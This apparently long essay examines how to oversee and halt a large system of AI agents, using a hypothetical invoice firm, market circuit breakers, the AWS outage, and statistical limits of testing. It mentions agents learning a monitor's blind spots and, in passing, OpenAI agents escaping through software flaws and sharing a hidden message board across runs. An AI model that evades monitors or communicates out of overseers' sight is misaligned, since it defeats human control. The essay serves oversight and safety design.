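Bainbridge also worried about what happens when a person has to take over. Skills fade without practice, and an operator needs time to build up a picture of what the system is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant. A finance manager who wakes to an alert at 3 a.m. won't have that picture. Bainbridge noted that a simulator can't reproduce an unknown fault, so she recommended training people in general strategies. The firm's staff could practise freezing payments and comparing the agents' records with the original invoices, which would be useful in many situations.

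### Better uses of human attention

People rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. This suggests that people engage more with a few meaningful decisions than with hundreds of small ones. Some of the rejected plans were probably matters of taste, so the figures don't measure how well people detect danger.

The invoice firm has several ways to use its staff:

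| Job | Time needed | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 278 hours a day, at 10 seconds each | Comes before the harm | People stop reading the requests |
| Setting limits | A few hours when the work changes | Works whatever the cause | Allows harm within the limits |
| Checking a random sample | One hour a day for 20 payments | Finds errors that no monitor flagged | Rarely finds a one-off |
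| Investigating alerts | Depends on false alarms | Can find a cause and connect separate events | Depends on what the monitors flag |
| Holding authority to stop | Very little until an emergency | Can end harm in progress | Useless if nobody has noticed the harm |

Sampling is good at finding problems that persist. Suppose the firm pays 200 invoices a day, and a false note makes two of those payments wrong each day. If a person checks 20 random payments a day against the original documents, the chance of including a wrong one is about 19% each day and 95% within 14 working days. The firm would then probably find a mistake that began in March within three weeks, rather than in June.

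Random sampling works poorly for rare events. In the 50 hours it takes to review the monitor's 1,010 alerts, staff could instead examine 1,000 random actions, but these would include a harmful one only about once in ten days. So the firm should use alerts to look for rare harm, and randomly sample the actions that no monitor flagged to learn what the monitors miss.

People can probably add the most by investigating. They can call a supplier, question whether a task makes sense, and remember that something similar happened last month. One person assigned to compare alerts over several weeks might have connected the May and June sightings of OpenAI's message board.

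These jobs still depend on what people can find out. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see enough of what it is doing and have enough control over it. They think developers too often add a pause button and neglect the first two. They cite a test in which five agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. If each of 200 invoices produced a record that long, reading them all would take 100 hours.

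Passi and Singh also want organisations to specify who may halt a process, withdraw an agent's access, inspect its records or require it to repeat its work. Without that authority, a supervisor can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a failure they could not have prevented. Their detailed cases come from one laboratory that was testing agents, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often it does. Still, the argument about authority seems right. At the invoice firm, a junior clerk who has to find a director before freezing payments will probably hesitate, especially if most earlier alarms were false.

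### What Article 14 requires

European law already requires some of this. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must supply a high-risk AI system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its abilities and limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply as appropriate and proportionate.

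The wording suits unforeseen failures fairly well, because someone can detect "unexpected performance" without a list of causes. But it applies only to high-risk systems, such as certain ones used in education or criminal proceedings, so it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary invoice system. It also doesn't require a person to approve every action. A firm could arguably satisfy it with good monitoring and people who have the time and power to respond.

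Article 14 also says that the people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this duty falls on the developer, while the organisation using the system controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and tiredness. Article 26(2) requires that organisation to assign competent people, but it doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that developers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. People's attention faded quickly in Anthropic's experiment, so a notice would probably do very little. Shorter shifts and fewer false alarms seem more promising.

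For systems that identify people remotely from physical features such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If the second person can see that the first has already agreed, the second check may add little.

### How far to trust AI monitors

The main reason to use AI monitors is that nothing else can read everything the agents do. A model can examine 100,000 actions a day and follow each run from start to finish, and in Anthropic's experiment the monitor's detection rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

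There is also some evidence that monitors can catch attacks their developers have not seen. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic examples of attacks that had got past auto mode, and Anthropic used them to improve the monitor. Apollo then tested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic did not have access to. The improved monitor caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. This is encouraging, but the new attacks came from the same testers and covered the same broad kinds of harm, so they were less surprising than a truly unforeseen failure would be.

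One argument against relying on AI monitors is that they can make the same errors as the models they check. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. So the invoice firm shouldn't rely on the same model to read letters and to check the readings.

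In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. This weakness is serious in a large agent system because a false permission can spread between agents, as it did in the Hugging Face incident.

Agents may also adapt to the monitor. OpenAI warns that a model working for long periods can learn an approval system's blind spots. A monitor's detection rate may therefore be lower in June than when it was measured in March, even if nobody has changed the monitor.

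Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm stops working. She thought an operator wouldn't if it had worked acceptably for a long time. The firm can test its monitors by planting harmless imitations of bad payments, but catching all of 50 imitations would still be consistent with a miss rate of about 6%, and the test wouldn't cover kinds of failure that nobody thought to imitate. The daily sample of unflagged payments is a useful supplement because it doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the failure in advance.

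Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though it found that human reviewers missed 86% of dangerous commands. Those reviewers were clicking through a stream of mostly routine requests. The invoice firm could instead reserve human review for a few decisions a day, such as confirming a supplier's new bank account, and give the reviewer enough time to check each one.

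## How can a system be stopped before anyone knows what is wrong?

An investigation can take days, and 100 agents can do a lot of harm in that time. The invoice firm therefore needs to be able to stop its agents before it knows what is wrong.

The circuit breaker in a house works this way. It cuts the power when the current passes a limit, whether the cause is a faulty kettle or a nail through a cable. In a large agent system, a circuit breaker is a rule that slows or halts activity when some measurement passes a limit. Several other measures also work without a diagnosis:

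| Measure | What triggers it | What it preserves | What it needs from the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker, which halts an activity | A measurement passes a limit | Whatever the activity could still harm | A reliable measurement, and a switch the agents can't change |
| Rate limit, which allows only so many actions a minute | Nothing, because it always applies | Time to notice a problem, and capacity for other users | One place that counts every request |
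| Staged release, which gives a new version to a few agents first | Any change of model or software | The agents still running the old version | Two versions that can run side by side |
| Independent cells, which are separate groups with their own stores | Nothing, because the separation is permanent | The groups that the failure hasn't reached | Groups that share as little as possible |
| Rollback, which returns to an earlier version | Bad results after a change | A way of working that has a track record | A complete copy of the old version, and data it can still use |
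| Safe fallback, which is a reduced way of working | The normal way fails, or people stop trusting it | The most important functions | A method that doesn't rely on the part that failed |

American stock exchanges first adopted circuit breakers in 1988. Stock markets provide some of the best evidence on how such rules work in practice, because many automated traders now respond to one another there and regulators publish detailed accounts when something goes wrong.

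### A five-second pause

On May 6, 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. Shortly after 2:30 p.m., they fell more than 5% further within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the two main American market regulators, describes a very brief but serious shortage of traders willing to buy.

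One large seller contributed to this "flash crash". According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, which summarises the regulators' final report, the seller wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. Its program fed in orders equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This made a feedback loop possible, because the program would sell faster whenever other programs traded more with one another.

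At 2:45:28, software at the futures exchange CME paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The software checked only whether the latest price would set off a chain of automatic sell orders large enough to move the price by more than six points, so it did not need to identify the seller. During the pause, selling eased and buyers returned, according to the final report, quoted in Drum (2010). CME's Terrence Duffy told the US Senate that trading reopened at 1056.75 and reached 1097 within three minutes (Duffy, 2010).

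That timing suggests the pause helped, but nobody can know how prices would have moved without it. The seller's program kept running until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. So if the pause ended the fall, it did so while one of the causes was still present.

A five-second pause gives trading programs time to place new orders, but it is too short for a person to find out what is wrong. Members of a regulatory advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A short pause would probably help with agents when the problem is their speed, as when Anthropic's agents flooded a job queue. It would do little about a false note in the store, because the note would still be there when the agents resumed.

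The pause also applied only to futures. About 14% of individual securities fell at least 10% below their 2:40 price, and some traded for a penny. The market-wide circuit breakers never tripped, because the market as a whole did not fall far enough.

The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a falling share so that more buyers could arrive. Some people told the CFTC and SEC that it had steadied prices, but others thought it had made things worse because impatient sellers sent their orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers. The regulators left the question open in their preliminary report, but the invoice firm should consider the second possibility. If a halt covers bank transfers but not refunds, an agent trying to finish its job may start issuing refunds.

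### Limits in stages

In June 2010, regulators approved five-minute pauses for individual shares whose prices moved sharply. A pause began only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could trigger a pause. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes a replacement, called "limit up-limit down", that prevents extreme trades by blocking any outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes.

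If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes and reopens with an auction. According to Moise (2023), the 15-second wait is meant to deal with momentary shortages of buyers or sellers, and the longer pause is meant to allow for a real change in what the share is worth. The invoice firm could similarly delay one unusual payment for a few minutes before halting all payments.

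Regulators also changed the market-wide rules. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day, and a fall of 20% stops it until the next day. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by a group of exchanges and trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Second-to-second price swings did settle after each reopening. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and there were no equally bad days without halts for comparison.

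The halts didn't prevent losses, since the index ended the third of those days down 12%. That doesn't mean they failed, because a pause can give traders time to think but can't change the bad news.

### More than a thousand halts

On August 24, 2015, the new limits themselves caused trouble. Share prices were falling sharply before the market opened, and safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of many shares. This left traders without a guide to the value of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the missing prices sent ETFs into rapid declines, which set off further halts.

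There were 1,278 trading halts on August 24, 2015. Markets Media reported an estimate that ETFs accounted for about 85% of them. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs paused. The funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest.

The delayed openings can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that holds only shares listed on the rival Nasdaq exchange also swung wildly.

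The limits also made it harder for prices to recover. For the most heavily traded funds, the band was 10% either side of the reference price until 9:45 a.m. and 5% after that. Suppose a fund worth $100 falls to the edge of its band twice before 9:45, and the band moves with it each time, so the price drops to $90 and then $81. After 9:45, the fund needs five rises of 5% to climb back above $100. In 2020, exchanges removed the double-width bands for some securities.

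ETF Trends' *ETF Mini Flash Crash Causes SEC To Rethink New Rules* (2015) credits the rules with preventing a repeat of the mass trade cancellations that followed the 2010 crash.

Each delay and halt was a reasonable way to protect one security, but together they removed information that traders in other securities needed. This was an interaction failure among safeguards. Something similar could happen at the invoice firm if a circuit breaker stopped the agents that record deliveries. The matching agents would find hundreds of invoices with no recorded delivery and might start accusing suppliers of fraud. Before adding a halt, the firm should check who relies on the work it would stop.

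People can also change their behaviour because they expect a halt. China's market-wide circuit breakers tripped on their first day in January 2016, and regulators suspended them the same week. A common explanation is that traders rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. Agents that can see how close they are to a limit might also rush to make payments before they reach it.

### When automated recovery joins the failure

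On October 19, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, disrupted services for over 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to software that kept an address record up to date, so that other computers could find a database service called DynamoDB. One program wrote plans for the record. For resilience, AWS ran three independent copies of a second program, called the Enactor, to put those plans into effect. The failure took four steps:

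1. One Enactor, running unusually slowly, confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and finished quickly.
3. The slow Enactor, whose check was by now out of date, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up process deleted plans that were much older than its own, including the one now in use.

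This left the address record empty and the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. The clean-up process had worked as intended, and having several Enactors for safety had made the sequence possible. The slow Enactor had, in effect, accidentally rolled the system back to a version that was about to be deleted. A deliberate rollback therefore needs a complete copy that nothing else will delete.

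Engineers identified the source within 50 minutes and restored the record by 2:25 a.m. But recovery then created its own problems. During the outage, thousands of physical servers had lost their leases, the temporary registrations they needed before they could host new customers' machines. The management software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts expired before they finished and went back into the queue. If software can renew 1,000 leases a minute and an attempt expires after five minutes, it can clear a queue of 5,000, but one of 10,000 may never clear. (These figures are invented.)

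AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually cleared the queues by limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines. Later, an automated health check marked working equipment as broken because new machines had entered service before their network settings arrived. The system automatically removed healthy capacity until engineers turned off that response at 9:36 a.m.

AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove after failed health checks. The limit acts as a circuit breaker on the safeguard itself. A similar limit would suit any agent that can suspend other agents, since an error by one monitor could otherwise shut down the whole system.

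The outage also tested AWS's separation into regions, which work as large cells. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still reach them. But some users of Redshift, another database service, could not run queries in any region, because Redshift relied on a login service in Virginia. The invoice firm could make the same mistake by dividing its agents into four groups that all use one list of suppliers.

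A fallback that starts only when an agent crashes or goes silent would miss many failures, because agents often fail by giving a confident wrong answer. AWS's support site had a similar problem. It switched to another region as planned, and its designers had set it to skip an account check if requests to it failed. But the check returned invalid answers, so the site did not skip it and locked out legitimate customers.

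### Causing faults on purpose

Chaos engineering tests a system's recovery by causing faults deliberately. Engineers at Netflix made the method well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off servers at random during working hours. In a typical test, engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as invoices processed per hour, and predict that it will stay normal. They then cause a fault in a small part of the system, compare the results with the prediction, and end the test early if it starts to do real harm.

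The invoice firm could make one group's store unavailable for ten minutes, or halt a payment agent halfway through its work. It would learn whether any supplier gets paid twice, and whether the staff know how to restart the agent.

Even preparing for a test can reveal a problem. While getting ready for one in 2019, the American exchanges found they had different plans for reopening the day after a full-day halt. They adopted a common procedure in March 2020, the same month as the four halts.

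But chaos engineering tests only faults that somebody thinks of causing. If AWS had switched off one Enactor, the others would presumably have taken over, and the test would have passed. To reproduce the October failure, a tester would have had to slow one Enactor down at the moment another was cleaning up. Small tests can also miss problems that appear only at scale, since renewing the leases of 50 servers reveals little about renewing thousands at once.

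Agents make the results even less reliable. They may record in their store that outages on Tuesdays never last long, and then behave differently in a real outage.

### Three triggers for the invoice firm

Suppose the firm pays 25 invoices an hour, worth $30 each on average, over an eight-hour day. It might choose these triggers:

| Measurement | Normal average | Limit | What happens above the limit |
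|---|---|---|---|
| Payments in an hour | 25 | 40 or 45 | The gate holds all payments |
| Suppliers' account numbers changed in a day | 2 | 6 | The gate holds payments to those suppliers and refuses further changes |
| Requests the gate refuses in an hour | 1 | 5 | The gate suspends the agents that made them |

The payment gate can count all of these without asking the agents. If the events are independent, the second and third triggers will each cause about one false halt a year. They matter because agents could pay the wrong people at the normal speed, which a trigger based on payment rate would miss.

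Setting the payment limit means weighing false halts against late ones. In a market, an unnecessary halt interferes with finding the right price, as *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes* points out. For the firm, suppose a false halt costs $400 in staff time and late payments. Suppose also that a fault adds 15 wrong payments an hour, which costs $450 an hour until the breaker trips. Over 2,000 working hours a year, and again assuming that payments are independent, the results would be:

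| Hourly limit | False halts a year | Yearly cost of false halts | Average time to catch the fault | Loss from each fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 45 | $18,000 | 1.3 hours | $600 |
| 40 | 4 | $1,600 | 2.2 hours | $1,000 |
| 45 | 0.2 | $100 | 5.3 hours | $2,400 |

A limit of 35 is clearly too strict. Raising the limit from 40 to 45 saves about $1,500 a year in false halts but adds about $1,400 to the cost of each fault, so 45 is better only if this kind of fault happens less than about once a year. For a fault that adds 100 payments an hour, the choice hardly matters, because even a limit of 45 would trip in about 22 minutes.

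Real invoices arrive in bunches, especially at the end of the month, so the firm would see more false halts than this. It could raise the limit on those days, but the wider bands of 2015 are a reason to test what happens when the limit drops back.

The table also leaves out the temptation, after a dozen false halts, to raise the limit or restart the agents without looking.

### After the halt

A halt can leave work half finished. Suppose a payment agent sends an order to the bank, and the breaker trips before the agent records it. After the restart, another agent sees an unpaid invoice and pays it again. To prevent this, the firm can give each invoice a unique payment number and have the bank refuse a second order with the same number. The firm should also record each order before sending it, so that staff can ask the bank about any order whose outcome is unclear.

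Markets face the same problem, because a halt doesn't reach everyone at once. In March 2020, staff at CME learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays. CME let all the trades stand, while the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 late trades. Either rule can work if people know it in advance. The final report on the 2010 crash, as quoted by Benzinga, found that uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled can make traders less willing to buy and sell.

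The halt also has to cover every copy of an agent. If staff switch off the 100 agents they know about, they may miss helpers that those agents launched or a job scheduled for midnight. Many firms also use software that restarts any program that stops, and it might treat a deliberate halt as a crash. It's safer to block the launch of new copies and withdraw the agents' access at the gate and at the bank, which works even if some copies keep running.

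The shared store will outlast the agents, so when they restart, they will read the same false note, or a message telling them to finish the payments that the halt interrupted. The firm should stop all writing to the store and save a copy for investigators. OpenAI's repair in July 2026 wiped the agents' message board, which destroyed the evidence. The firm can then restart the agents with only confirmed facts and restore other notes as staff check them. Rolling back to an earlier model isn't enough if the old model reads notes written by the new one.

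A four-hour halt also leaves a backlog of 100 invoices, and paying them all at once would trip the breaker again. If the gate releases 40 payments an hour, 25 for new invoices and 15 for the backlog, the firm catches up in just under seven hours. AWS likewise relaxed its limits on new requests gradually, over more than two hours.

Many people should be able to stop the agents, but only a few should be able to restart them. A timer usually ends a market halt, which is reasonable because traders can use the pause to reconsider their prices. A false note will still be false after 15 minutes, so the invoice firm shouldn't restart its agents on a timer. A named person who isn't under pressure to clear the backlog should decide when to restart them, and the agents should have no way to lift the halt or change its limits.

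Whoever decides whether to restart the system may have to do so without knowing the cause of the fault. One option is to restart a single group of 25 agents with a low payment limit and wait to see whether the fault returns. If it used to appear about once a day among 100 agents, it might appear once every four days among 25. The group would then have to run for about 12 days for a fault that was still there to have a 95% chance of reappearing. A fault that arises only when all 100 agents work together might not reappear until the last group is back.

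## How can anyone judge that such a system is safe enough?

Even with limits, monitors and a way to stop them, someone at the invoice firm has to decide whether the agents are safe enough to pay real suppliers. The obvious evidence is a long series of tests in which nothing went wrong.

### What clean tests prove

Suppose the firm tests its agents on 100,000 actions and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each action had a 3 in 100,000 chance of failing, the firm would see no failures in a test of this size about 5% of the time. It can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about three divided by the number of trials.

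The firm's agents take 100,000 actions a day, so that rate would still allow three failures a day. The firm would need three years without a failure to show with the same confidence that failures happen less than once a year. It replaces the model every few months, so no model would run that long.

Even the limit of 3 in 100,000 depends on several assumptions:

- **The tests resemble real work.** Tidy practice invoices reveal little about forged ones.
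- **Somebody notices every failure.** If the testers catch only half, the limit doubles to 6 in 100,000.
- **The system stays the same.** A new model or a store full of new notes makes the old results less relevant.
- **The actions are independent.** If the 100,000 actions come from 200 runs, and each run tends to go well or badly as a whole, the firm really has about 200 trials. The limit is then 1.5% of runs.

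The assumption that trials are independent causes the most trouble in a large agent system. An interaction failure can involve all 100 agents, so it makes sense to count each day of the whole system as one trial. After 100 days without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% a day, which still allows seven or eight failures in a year of 250 working days. The agents took 10 million actions in those 100 days, but this doesn't lower the limit because the actions aren't independent trials.

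### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied similar reasoning to software that people's lives depend on. Suppose a system's chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait an average of 114 years.

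Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell steadily as programmers removed its bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

They also considered using three separately written versions and taking a vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested for 100 years would probably never see two fail together. If they assumed the versions were independent, they would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300. The invoice firm has the same problem with its layers of monitoring. Tests can reveal a weakness the layers share, but can't rule out very rare shared failures.

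Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer who knew nothing else about a program should believe after watching it run without failure. If it has run cleanly for a time *T*, the chance that it will run cleanly for a further time *t* is:

T / (T + t)

After 90 days without a failure, the invoice firm would have a 50% chance of another 90 and a 90% chance of another 10. An observer could be more confident if they started with a strong belief that the program was reliable, but they would need good reasons for that belief.

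A developer's track record is weak evidence that a new system is safe enough. By a similar calculation, a method that has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing in the next. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not nearly enough to demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

Testing becomes less productive as it continues. In one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. Early testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures, so those that remain cause failures only rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

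This is less discouraging for the invoice firm than for an aircraft maker. If three payments a day go wrong and each costs $30, the firm loses about $22,500 a year, which it might accept. Tests that find no failures are good evidence about frequent, cheap failures, but nearly useless as evidence about one that would happen once in ten years and ruin the firm.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that it doesn't depend on such reliable software. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that barred engineers from assuming safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further protection.

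### The chance that the next failure is new

Most real tests do find failures, and these can be used to estimate how likely the next failure is to be of a type not yet seen. Suppose the firm logs 200 failures and sorts them by type, and 12 of them are the only examples of their type. The Good-Turing estimate of that chance is 12/200, or 6%.

This is because 12 of the 200 failures in the log are each the only one of their type. Each of those 12, or 6% of the log, would have looked new to someone who had seen only the other 199 failures.

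Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking German codes in the Second World War, according to *STADS* (2018), which applies ecologists' methods for discovering species to software testing. By the same estimate, the firm will probably see a new type after about 17 more failures (1/0.06).

Comparing two teams' lists, as in the example with 40 failure modes each, gives an estimate of how many types of failure are missing. The Good-Turing method needs only one log and estimates how often the missing types will turn up. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, argue that this frequency is more useful than the number of missing types for deciding whether to release software. Ten defects in an obscure menu put fewer users at risk than one on the sign-in screen.

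The estimate they call a conservative upper bound exceeds the true figure only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true figure averaged 7.7%, but the estimate was too low in 43% of the samples. A firm that needs a safe limit should therefore add a margin.

The margin can be large. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee, proved by McAllester and Ortiz in 2003, that the error from *N* samples will be no more than:

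1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

Here γ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 200 failures and a γ of 5%, the margin is 36 percentage points, so the firm's estimate is 6% but the true figure could be as high as 42%. With 20,000 failures, the margin would be under four points. The usual error is probably much smaller than the margin, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible pattern of failures.

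The estimate also depends on what counts as a type of failure. If the firm treats false notes about bank accounts and false notes about deliveries as separate types, more failures will be the only examples of their type, and the estimate will rise. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the existing safeguards would not deal with it. This suits the firm's purpose, since a failure that its payment gate already blocks needs no new safeguard.

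Testers who check the estimate every day and stop as soon as it looks good will tend to stop on a lucky day. Li and colleagues address this problem with a method that works like a bet. A gambler stakes $1 against the claim that at least 3% of runs will reveal a new type of failure. Each run that reveals none multiplies the stake by 1.03, and each run that reveals one wipes out nearly all of it. If the claim were true, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20.

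The gambler needs about 100 runs without a new type to reach $20. The testers can then reject the claim, however often they have looked at the results. The full method spreads the money over many bets that start at different times, because new types appear mostly at the beginning. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, Li and colleagues got tighter limits with this method than with a simple Good-Turing method that corrects for repeated looks.

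*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that a similar estimate is possible when tests have revealed no errors. The firm could count kinds of behaviour instead of failures. Suppose 200 of 10,000 runs each used a sequence of tools that no other run used. The next run then has about a 2% chance of using a new sequence. If a first failure would have to involve a new sequence, the chance of one in the next run is at most about 2%. But agents spread a false note through ordinary reading and writing, which may not involve a new sequence, so this method could easily miss that failure.

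### Why changing agents weaken the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that future failures come from the same source as past ones. Under that assumption, Li and colleagues prove that the chance of a new type of failure can only fall as testing continues, and will eventually approach zero.

At the invoice firm, the risk of new kinds of failure can rise again. A new model may fail in ways the old one never did, and agents can also start to fail differently when a rule changes, as the retailer's stock agent did.

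Repairs can have the same effect. Suppose 10% of runs stop early because an agent can't open a supplier's website, and the firm fixes this. Those runs now go on to steps that nobody has observed, and any of them could fail in a new way. For this reason, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe their estimate as a snapshot, valid only for the software in its current state.

Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where the test tasks differ from real ones in a known way. This would help if, for instance, the firm tested too many foreign invoices, but not with a new model, because nobody knows beforehand how its behaviour will differ.

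The firm can at least notice when its estimate has gone out of date, by starting a new log after every change of model and comparing it with the old one. If the old estimate was 6% and still holds, two or three of the next 40 failures should be of new types. Eight or more would be a strong sign that the old log no longer describes the system, since that would happen by chance less than once in 200 times.

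### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some failures are familiar but too rare to show up in a test. A model might refuse a dangerous request 99,999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measured each request's probability of producing a harmful answer, even when it hadn't yet produced one.

They found that the probabilities of a harmful answer for the worst requests grow fairly regularly as the number of requests increases. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 requests will have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer could forecast these risks after only 1,000 requests,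 even if none had produced a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give developers false confidence. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

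Measuring such small probabilities can take a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the computation by steering the model towards harmful answers and then correcting the estimate for the steering. If steering makes a particular answer 1,000 times as likely, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of an appearance.

These methods are useful, but somebody has to name a behaviour before anyone can forecast it. The methods also assume that later requests will resemble the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the requests differ. Their experiments covered single answers from models that are now old, so it is unclear whether the results would be as regular for a group of agents with a shared store.

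### Can machines anticipate what people cannot?

AI can also search for failures directly through automated red-teaming, in which one model writes tests intended to make another misbehave. Perez and colleagues used this approach in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) and found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot, which also sometimes gave out real people's telephone numbers as its own.

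The forecasts can help direct such a search. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model that could write many tests and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, only slightly better than the 54% from always choosing the option that won more often. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

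A simulation has a clear advantage over a team at a whiteboard because it can reveal failures that nobody thought of beforehand. The invoice firm could simulate copies of its agents dealing with invented suppliers for 10,000 days. If a certain chain of events happened once in 2,000 days on average, the simulation would almost certainly include it, whereas the firm would wait an average of eight years to see it in real life.

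But something still has to recognise the failure. An automated search can look for any day on which money went to an unconfirmed account, because the firm has already decided that this is unacceptable. It can't reliably report harm that neither the firm nor the judging model classifies as harmful. A search of OpenAI's package service might have found the software flaws that let the agents out, but it would probably have reported the message board only if somebody had specified that separate runs must not communicate.

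The simulation also contains only the suppliers, banks and thieves that somebody put into it. Using the same model to play the agents, invent the tests and judge the results would bring back the problem of shared errors.

Jones and colleagues describe another difficulty with searches that deliberately optimise for bad behaviour. They can find failures too rare ever to matter, and they can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. A search may therefore find nothing even when the agents often fail.

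So machines can probably anticipate many failures that people would miss, especially those that depend on long or tedious combinations of events, but people still have to decide what counts as a loss. If "unforeseeable" means what a competent team could not have found with the tools available, fewer failures will qualify as search tools improve. A firm in 2027 may be able to find overnight a failure that nobody could have predicted in 2024, so it would have less excuse for missing it.

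### Safety cases and their doubts

Deciding whether to let the agents work takes more than one estimate, so a safety case brings the evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

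The invoice firm might claim that its agents can't lose more than $50,000 a month through bad payments. Part of its case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| All money leaves through the payment gate | The bank's list of ways to withdraw money | A forgotten company credit card |
| The gate enforces the monthly cap | A proof about its software, and test payments | An agent might be able to change the cap |
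| Staff will notice a repeated error within three weeks | Results from planted errors | Staff may check less carefully when no test is under way |
| Staff can stop all the agents within ten minutes | A recent drill | Everyone knew that the drill was coming |

None of these claims requires a complete list of the ways agents can fail. A claim that the agents will never accept a false note would be much harder to defend.

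The column of doubts matters as much as the evidence. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater, meaning a reason a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. The firm can resolve the doubt by investigating it, change the system, or record that the doubt remains and explain why it accepts the risk.

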